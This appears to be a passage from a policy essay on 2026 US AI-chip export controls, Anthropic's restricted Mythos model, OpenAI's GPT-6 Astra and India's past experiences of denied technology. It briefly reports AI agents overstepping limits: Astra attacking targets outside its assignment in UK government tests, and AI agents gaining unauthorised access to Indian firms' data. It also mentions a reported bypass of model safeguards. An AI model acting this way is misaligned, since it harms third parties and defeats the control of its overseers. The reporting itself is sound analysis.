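American companies get no exemption from this restriction, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, but not computing power used to generate new text, images or code. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep those customers.

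The limit is low. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, as in Colossus, 758 chips need little more than one megawatt. By comparison, CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027.

The Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign companies and individuals that take part in evasion could be temporarily banned from receiving American exports or placed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive them. Import restrictions could cost Malaysia or Thailand far more than the licence requirement does, because a country that loses access to chips can still sell its goods to Americans.

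### The evidence for diversion

The US government's main argument is that controls on China are of little use if Chinese companies can get the same chips through a neighbouring country, by smuggling or renting them. A company can buy chips lawfully for a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and then smuggle them to China. A Chinese customer can also rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, which works just as well for training a model, and then copy the trained parameters to China.

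The evidence of smuggling comes mostly from investigations and press reports. The 2025 rule cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The largest public case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Johnson writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Megaspeed's founder reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

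According to Periódico La Voz's *Estados Unidos endurece controles a la exportación de chips de IA* (2026), American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies over possible false declarations. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that Megaspeed says it obeys all applicable laws, and the allegations remain unproven. The case seems to have influenced the politics, because BIS released the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal connected with Megaspeed.

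Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of its chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go to buyers elsewhere without entering the country. This explains the suspicious-looking gap, which shows only that the place on an invoice is a poor guide to where a chip ends up.

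Renting happened openly and on a much larger scale. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, as controls on China tightened. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them.

BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. It now maintains that a 2023 control always applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it invites companies that broke this control to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new restriction, because BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it such powers and Congress has not passed it.

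The purpose of the data-centre restriction is therefore easy to defend, but its treatment of those who relied on the old advice is not. A Malaysian operator that signed a long lease with ByteDance did what BIS had said was allowed. Malaysia's government had no part in changing the rule and now faces threats over how well the operator complies. By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, this is a more justified complaint than not being invited to a summit.

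The January 2026 decision also weakens the security argument, because Washington is now willing to consider allowing sales of H200s directly to Chinese buyers. Washington's best answer is that a licence lets officials examine each sale and attach conditions, whereas nobody examined the rentals.

### Objections to the selection of countries

The choice of Brazil is the hardest to understand. Brazil is not on the *National Law Review*'s list of top importers, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule never explains why Brazil belongs with four South-East Asian hubs. The newsletter suspects that the reason is a data-centre complex under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. *Exame* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that work on the first phase is under way and that ByteDance is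 considering expanding its data centres in Brazil. If this is the reason, Washington is acting on a risk that has yet to materialise, and it could have said so. *Exame* also notes that there is no general veto on sales to Brazil and that the rule does not by itself block any particular project.

BIS can defend the exemption for American buyers on enforcement grounds, since a company based in the United States has more to lose from breaking American law. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets, and a national security rule that helps the home industry invites suspicion about the government's motives. CSIS had criticised the 2025 rule for a similar effect. Local data-centre owners with loans to repay and a slow approval process ahead would probably lease their buildings to American companies that already had permission.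 Switching to another supplier would then become more expensive each year.

Rich countries outside the most favoured group also have grievances. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the categories that exempt their manufacturers from needing a licence, and they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

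CSIS also warned that tight limits would push middle-tier states away from the United States. It expected them to accept the 2025 rule publicly, resent it privately, and then look for alternatives. They might move towards China or, more probably, build their own modest set of chips and open-weight models, which would reduce their dependence on both powers. CSIS did not expect this to happen quickly, because Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's and China would need most of them at home.

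CSIS expected Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to be among the countries hurt most by the 2025 rule, but the rule never took effect, so the forecast was never tested. The 2026 rule applies to fewer countries but forces a starker choice on data-centre owners, who may have to give up either large Chinese customers or American chips. That might reduce Chinese influence in the region or persuade Chinese companies to bring their own hardware.

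### Whether the limits matter to poor countries

Of the five countries in the 2026 rule, Singapore is high-income and the other four are upper-middle-income. The list of about 45 countries leaves out most of Africa, but includes Sudan and Libya because they are under arms embargoes. Buyers in most low-income countries can still order H100s without a licence, as long as they do not use them to serve large Chinese customers.

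Even the 2025 rule, which covered almost every country, would have let most poor countries import more chips than they could afford. CSIS estimated that a country's full allocation of 49,900 chips would cost about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 a chip. The £80 million (about $100 million) pledged at Bletchley for AI work in Africa would have bought about 4,000 chips, a twelfth of one country's allocation. At that price, the small-order exemption would have let a single ministry buy over $42 million worth of chips a year without a licence. If each chip used as much power as those in Colossus, running the full allocation would have taken about 75 megawatts of continuous power, as much as over 60,000 households use.

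In practice, the rule would have constrained perhaps half a dozen middle-tier countries. CSIS reports that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in top-tier countries, and that only four middle-tier countries had plans for more than one gigawatt. Malaysia's capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and India had about 3 gigawatts planned. Most of the other middle-tier countries lack computing power mainly because they lack money and electricity, so they would still be short of it if the US lifted all its export controls.

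CSIS argued that telling countries they were never going to win is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try", and that people resent the second even when it has no practical effect. This complaint is about recognition, and a country that would never have reached its cap can make it sincerely.

Controls on a regional hub can also affect its neighbours. A start-up in Laos or Bolivia is more likely to rent computing power from a data centre in Thailand or Brazil than to buy chips, so a delay in chip deliveries there could raise the start-up's costs. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and American cloud companies, which are exempt, may well supply the computing power instead.

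### How the governments responded

Singapore and Malaysia, which had built much of their data-centre industry on American chips, promised within two days to cooperate. Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act firmly against companies that used the country to get around them. He said his government tracks the chips used in Singapore and could help American officials with checks. The same day, his digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary in charge of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

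Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply, although he was unsure how the rule would affect individual companies' financing. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. The German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, on a site for investors, reported double-digit falls in the shares of Malaysian data-centre companies the day after the announcement. The previous week, Johari had said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

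Brazil was slower to respond. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), published shortly after the announcement, included no statement yet from the government or Brazilian buyers on the size of the effect. The government was then preparing tax incentives for data centres, so it had reason to want both American chips and foreign investors.

The harshest criticism came from Beijing, which accused Washington of economic coercion, according to *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos* (Erlich, 2026). The statements reported from Singapore and Malaysia contain no such accusation. BIS weighs a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so a government that wants chips for its companies has a strong reason to keep any anger private, and the restraint of these two governments does not show that they consent.

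## Developer-led safety arrangements and access to Claude Mythos

American export law controls where chips may go, but until June 2026 the companies that trained frontier models mostly decided who could use them. In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. It offered the model to about 50 organisations it chose, none of them known to be from a developing country.

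### Who takes part in the developers' arrangements

Each leading developer writes its own safety policy, which sets out the tests it will run on new models and the precautions it will take if they prove dangerous. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A company can change its policy when it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and no government had a vote on the change.

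The developers also share safety research and information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. All six are American. Only companies that build frontier models can join, which excludes governments and almost every company in developing countries other than China.

Governments take part in testing before release. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models to the US government's testing centre, and that officials were pressing Meta to do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos in April. AISI was the only known user outside the United States until shortly before June, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15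 countries*. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, but membership does not give it such access.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The signatories were all American, so neither Britain nor any developing country took part, although people worldwide use the companies' products.

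### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at writing and reasoning about code also made it very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

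Such a tool can help a system's owner repair it or help an intruder break in, and Anthropic had no safeguards that would reliably allow the first use and block the second. It therefore chose a staged release, which means giving a model to a small group first and widening access as the risks become easier to control. OpenAI had done the same in 2019 with GPT-2, a much weaker text model. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected defenders access to Mythos and up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair important software before other companies had comparable models.

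All twelve founding partners, counting Anthropic itself, are based in the United States:

- ten technology and security companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks
- one bank, JPMorgan Chase
- one non-profit, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software that people in many countries write and use.

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The Financial Times describes the first group as largely American.

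Anthropic's reasons were partly geopolitical. In its launch announcement, the company argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and presented the security of critical infrastructure as a priority for democratic countries. A government outside that group could reasonably conclude that protecting its banks and power stations was not the programme's first priority.

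### Requests and warnings from outside

Indian payment companies asked for access within ten days so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) names Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which runs the payment app Paytm. According to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the new danger "as big as a threat of war" and told the country's banks to prepare a joint response.

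Banks in rich countries were also waiting. CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reports that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called in April for all institutions to have access. Anthropic's head for Britain said in mid-April that British banks would get Mythos within about a week, but at the end of May the governor of the Bank of England said they had still not worked out access. The main divide in early access was therefore between American organisations and everyone else. However, Anthropic had put European banks next in line and had made no such announcement about Indian banks.

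Banks in poor countries have less protection while they wait for access to Mythos. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* cites IMF findings that rules on financial cybersecurity are often inadequate in emerging and developing economies. Many countries have no national strategy for financial cybersecurity. The guide, published by CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for the poor, adds that models like Mythos will probably put developing countries further behind, and that it was unclear whether Glasswing's benefits would reach small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile money operators.

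According to Kutler and Weldon, IMF staff have also warned that extreme losses from cyberattacks could cause funding strains and raise doubts about banks' solvency. The IMF staff were concerned about the stability of the whole financial system, in which a weak bank in one country can cause trouble in another.

The guide's main example is a July 2024 ransomware attack on a single technology company that served hundreds of small banks in rural India. Nearly 300 institutions temporarily lost their payment systems, and customers could not withdraw cash or pay digitally. A programme like Glasswing could protect such banks with little effort, since one vetted supplier with access to Mythos could have checked the software they all relied on.

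### The second group, and whether India was in it

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and most provided critical infrastructure to many other countries. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It again did not name the organisations.

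A person familiar with the matter named 14 of the countries to the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. India is the only developing country among them. The new group also included American companies. If it had British members too, that would make 16 countries, which might be the full list. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this.

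The estimate of 100 million people explains part of the pattern. Only four African countries (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo) have that many people, so a supplier serving every bank in Rwanda or Senegal would fall far short. Anthropic did not present the figure as a strict requirement, but ranking partners by the number of people at risk favours multinational companies and very large countries, even if people in a small country are equally exposed.

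Reports conflict on India's access to Mythos. In the first week of June, Business Standard's *Select Indian entities get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* cited unnamed sources who put the number of Indian organisations with access in single digits. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing: Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) named four government agencies that were "understood to have received access", including CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team.

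S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, contradicted this on the record a month later. On 3 July he said India was still talking to American officials about access to Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later he said access was still under negotiation and CERT-In was doing a "dry run" with other models, according to the news agency IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

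Krishnan's account is more reliable because he spoke under his own name and CERT-In belongs to his ministry. The Indian Express later moved closer to his version. By early November it had reported, in *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, that CERT-In had "recently" received access, and it described its June story as having said that the agency was "in contention".

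The reports can be reconciled because Anthropic required every new organisation to meet its security requirements before using the model, so in June the Indian agencies had probably been chosen but not yet admitted. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an American export order later that month covered the newer Mythos 5 and cut off even the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The order probably delayed India further. The most likely explanation is that India was in the second group, but that its main cybersecurity agency had no access in mid-July and got it in the following months. Krishnan was speaking for the government, so a few private Indian organisations may have started using the model earlier.

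### The case for a small group, and the case against it

Anthropic defends staged release on two grounds. Every additional user adds some risk that the model will reach a criminal, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and most of the benefit does not depend on having access. A hospital in Peru and a bank in New York both run Linux and use the same few web browsers, so a partner's repair to that software protects both once they install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) argues that fixing the partners' code reduces risk for billions of end users.

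A head start is also useful only if it is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The programme was supposed to use that time to repair the most important software.

The main reply is that banks and governments also run software that nobody else uses. Payment companies write their own code, and many banks still have decades-old systems connected to newer ones, which is where CGAP's guide locates many of the weaknesses. Repairs to Linux do not fix these systems. If a bank cannot examine its own systems until attackers have equally good tools, it gets no head start.

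Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian specialist in digital business, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that early warning, access for testing and time to prepare are concentrated among a few actors. He also argues that developing countries do not help decide what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. He accepts that shared global principles are needed, but wants them backed by practical preparation, such as joint exercises and limited testing partnerships.

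### What happened to the flaws

By 22 May the programme's partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a real bank's website. These repairs helped people in every country, which supports Anthropic's argument.

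Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Mythos flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in over 1,000 such projects. Security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094, or 62%, as serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

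The backlog remained in the autumn. Anthropic's public tracking page (2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects by 2 November, of which 629, or about 12%, are known to have been repaired. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records when they listed 421 repairs and calculated that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of its findings to maintainers.

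The figures weaken the claim that shared repairs protect everyone, at least for the first seven months, but they don't strongly support wider access either. If the people who confirm and repair flaws are already overloaded, more users scanning the same open-source projects would mostly produce duplicate reports. Access was most valuable to organisations that could scan and repair their own code, as Paytm and Razorpay had asked to do. Most partners found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, found 400.

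Excluded banks could do part of the work with other tools. Krishnan told a conference on 3 July that existing models could handle about 60 to 70% of India's testing exercise. By 13 July, IANS was reporting the same figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered, which is a different claim. Neither report explains how anyone measured it. Anthropic also concedes that public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Excluded banks were therefore worse placed against a skilled attacker with a Mythos-class model.

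Other developers had also begun to catch up, as expected. By June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and was available to a larger group of trusted partners, according to the Financial Times. Kutler and Weldon mention claims that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Fable 5, a constrained version of Mythos 5.

Developer control has not always kept outsiders safe. CERT-In disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gained unauthorised access to sensitive data of Indian firms. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos was also not reserved for defence. The newspaper cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use it for "offensive cyber operations".

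Who controls the servers affects how useful access is to a foreign government. CERT-In now has Mythos but uses it only for small, controlled experiments, because it does not want to put sensitive data on servers it does not control.

### Who can get Mythos now

Anthropic widened access in stages. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic offered Mythos 5's security functions to more defenders through partner companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access to its newer Mythos models, on terms given in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

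| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

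A mobile money operator in Tanzania would probably need only the first level. It would have to pay for a Claude plan, verify its identity and business registration, and meet some basic security requirements, none of which depends on how many customers it has. Its biggest problem might be finding staff who can confirm and fix the flaws.

Some barriers remain. Anthropic reviews every application for the top level together with the US government, and its examples of suitable systems include the infrastructure for transfers between banks. A central bank in a developing country that wanted to test its national payment system at this level would therefore need the US government's cooperation. Applicants also need a Claude account, which Anthropic does not offer everywhere. The Democratic Republic of Congo gained official access only in late September, after its government approached the company,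 according to *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026). Many Congolese had been using Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Anthropic has put some money towards poorly funded public bodies, but only in the United States. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A small African government with similar problems would not qualify.

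On the whole, the record supports Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April better than its choice of who got access first. Anthropic explained why it could not release the model, and the wait for an open application process lasted six months. But it never published the list of members, so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its criteria fairly. On this point, Anthropic falls short of Buchanan and Keohane's standards.

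### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted fewer uses of its own most dangerous model. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

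Britain's AISI again took part in the testing, examining an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. This is good evidence that the full functions are dangerous when used carelessly as well as maliciously.

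For most people in developing countries, OpenAI's method is less restrictive. A programmer in Nairobi can use Astra for everything except advanced hacking, whereas in April she could not use Mythos at all. For a bank's security team, the two methods have much the same effect, because it needs the restricted functions. Anthropic's system has since moved closer to OpenAI's. Ordinary customers get models that block dangerous requests, and approved security teams get fewer blocks.

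Developers also no longer decide alone who gets early access to their models. In June, OpenAI needed US government clearance even for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not quite the process the company thought best. A foreign bank that wants early access to such a model may now have to persuade the US government as well as the developer.

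## India's response to denied technology: supercomputers, rocket engines and Claude

India spent much of the summer of 2026 asking for access to Mythos. Foreign governments had withheld technology from India before. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell the country the supercomputer it wanted, and in 1993 Russia, under American pressure, cancelled the transfer of a rocket engine design. India built its own supercomputer in three years and its own rocket engine in about twenty. In June 2026 an American order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models, and Indian business leaders again called for domestic technology.

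### The Cray supercomputer and PARAM

India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had reached a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock.

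Washington then approved the sale of a smaller, $20 million model in October 1987, the X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, a minister told India's upper house that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used the same type of processor as the larger one, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987). India's weather centre, NCMRWF, dedicated its Cray on 25 March 1989.

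The popular story that America denied India a supercomputer, which appears in *Supercomputing in India* by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), is only partly true. Washington withheld the larger model but agreed to sell a smaller one ten months before the Indian government opened C-DAC in August 1988. It also restricted how India could use the smaller machine. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that American security staff guarded the weather centre's Cray until 1994 and that India could not use it for space or nuclear research.

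According to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, C-DAC's founders were motivated by the delays in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the job themselves. The government gave them three years and 375 million rupees, about $27 million at the 1988 exchange rate, although Patnaik, writing in the mid-1990s, converted it to $12 million. C-DAC could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so it linked many cheap imported ones and split each calculation among them. It designed everything except the chips. After about 300 person-years of work, it delivered the 256-processor PARAM 8000 in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget.

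Supercomputer speed is usually measured in megaflops, or millions of arithmetic operations a second. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* gives a peak of 941 megaflops for an American research centre's four-processor X-MP, or about 235 per processor. The comparison below assumes that India's machine had the same processors.

| Machine | Processors | Peak speed (megaflops) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/24 | 2 | about 470 | Refused |
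| Cray X-MP/14 | 1 | about 235 | In use from March 1989 |
| PARAM 8000 | 256 | about 1,000 | Delivered in mid-1991 |

PARAM's theoretical peak speed was twice that of the Cray that India had been refused. In real applications it reached only 100 to 200 megaflops, because the processors spent much of their time waiting for one another. Crays also fell short of their peak in ordinary use, so PARAM was probably closer to the Cray India already had than to the one it had been refused. Users had to rewrite their programs for PARAM. After engineers moved the weather centre's forecasting code to it, a former C-DAC engineer who had joined Cray's parent company said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, who like him had a product to sell, replied that the code had been written for a Cray and that PARAM still met the benchmarks.

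India never received its second Cray. A March 1993 *Washington Post* report by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes the $10 million machine, which Cray built in about 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to stop India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then it had owned a PARAM for over a year, which must have made withdrawing easier.

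Auerbach quotes both sides of the American argument. Cray's trade director complained that Washington had created a competitor. A PARAM cost $350,000, and universities in Britain, Canada and Germany had bought one. India could also use its own machines in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, replied that a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Indian newspapers had reported that guards at the weather centre turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for work on missiles. Cray cited this as evidence that the safeguards worked, but it also suggested that missile designers wanted the machine.

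If an X-MP/24 had arrived when the smaller Cray did, India would have had it only about two and a half years before PARAM. India would probably have built parallel computers even without a refusal. Its nuclear research centre in Bombay and its National Aerospace Laboratories had been developing their own for about ten years by 1996, so they began before the Cray deal was settled. The laboratories' former director said in Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) that theirs would have been the first if money had come sooner. The Cray dispute seems to have brought money and a deadline to research that was already under way.

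C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines by 1996, four of them abroad, but India continued to buy American supercomputers. In 1994 IBM installed one at the same institute in Bangalore, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, and it ran at 1.4 billion operations a second, faster than the first PARAM's peak. Two years later, the nuclear centre in Bombay, which had its own machines, was planning to buy a Cray once American controls had eased. In 2018 India's weather agencies installed the country's fastest supercomputer, which TOP500 identified as a Cray.

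### The rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which must both be kept extremely cold. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so engineers use it in the upper stages of rockets that carry heavy satellites to high orbits. India's space agency, ISRO, began a cryogenic rocket programme in 1986 but abandoned it in favour of a foreign partnership, according to The Wire Science.

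Finding a partner took several attempts. Frontline, an Indian magazine, reports that Japan refused to share its engine and that talks over an American one failed. France offered an engine for 10 billion rupees, which the Indian finance ministry rejected as too expensive. In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract for 2.35 billion rupees with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space agency. The Wire Science reports that ISRO would have received two engines, along with the technology and training.

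The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting states to limit the spread of missiles. In May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos, banning licensed American exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them. According to a State Department statement kept by the Federation of American Scientists, all the regime's members considered the deal contrary to its guidelines. Russia suspended the contract after further pressure from President Clinton. The Week (2026), citing ISRO's annual report, dates the suspension to October 1993.

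The American case against the engine itself was weak. Cryogenic rockets take days to fuel, which makes them poor missiles, and no country has ever deployed one as a missile. Ghoshal points out in *India's GSLV Mark III* that India already had long-range solid-fuel missiles. Washington's better argument was about consistency. The regime restricts launch-vehicle technology in general because much of it can be used in missiles, and an exception for India would have invited others.

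Russia still sold India seven working engines and two mock-ups, but not the know-how to build them. ISRO kept launching with Russian engines while it tried to build its own, and in 1995–96 it put almost half of its $330 million budget into the new launcher, according to FlightGlobal. The engine it built copied the Russian design, according to Frontline's *Russian route*. ISRO's chairman at the time claimed that some Russian drawings had arrived before the cancellation. The Indian engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on its second in January 2014.

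ISRO's senior staff blamed the "denial" for the 20 years it took to develop the engine, which matches the 20 years and three months from October 1993 to January 2014. But the cancellation caused that whole delay only if the contract would have produced an Indian-made engine at once. If ISRO had needed until 2000 to learn to build it with Russian teachers, the cancellation added about 14 years. Part of that delay also had domestic causes. Police arrested the head of the engine project in 1994 on spying charges that the courts later threw out, and Deccan Chronicle blames this as well as the embargo. The Space Review attributes the delay to the difficulty of the technology.

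India would almost certainly have wanted such an engine anyway, since it had started work on one before the Russian contract. Had ISRO kept to its 1986 programme and needed the same 20 years, it would have succeeded in about 2006, earlier than it did. Choosing a foreign supplier who could be pressured therefore also delayed the engine. Despite its grievance, India joined the regime in June 2016, and the State Department praised its "excellent non-proliferation and export control credentials".

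### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released its newest model in two forms a few days before the order. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block dangerous requests, especially for hacking. Mythos 5, for approved security teams, is the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that both models now needed an export licence for any location outside the United States and any foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

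An official told Axios that another company had reported a way around the safeguards and that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences. CNN learned that the company was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said it had received no detailed written justification, so foreign governments had even less to examine or dispute.

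Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not easily sort users by nationality. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, without logging in to Claude itself.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available worldwide. Organisations that already had the first version of Mythos kept it, as Constantin reported at the time. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

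MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* lists several concessions by Anthropic. The company added filters against harmful hacking requests, temporarily sent some routine coding work to Opus 4.8, and promised the US government early access to new models and information about misuse. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reports that the restrictions on Mythos 5 continued in practice for Indians after July, with access limited to the original Glasswing members.

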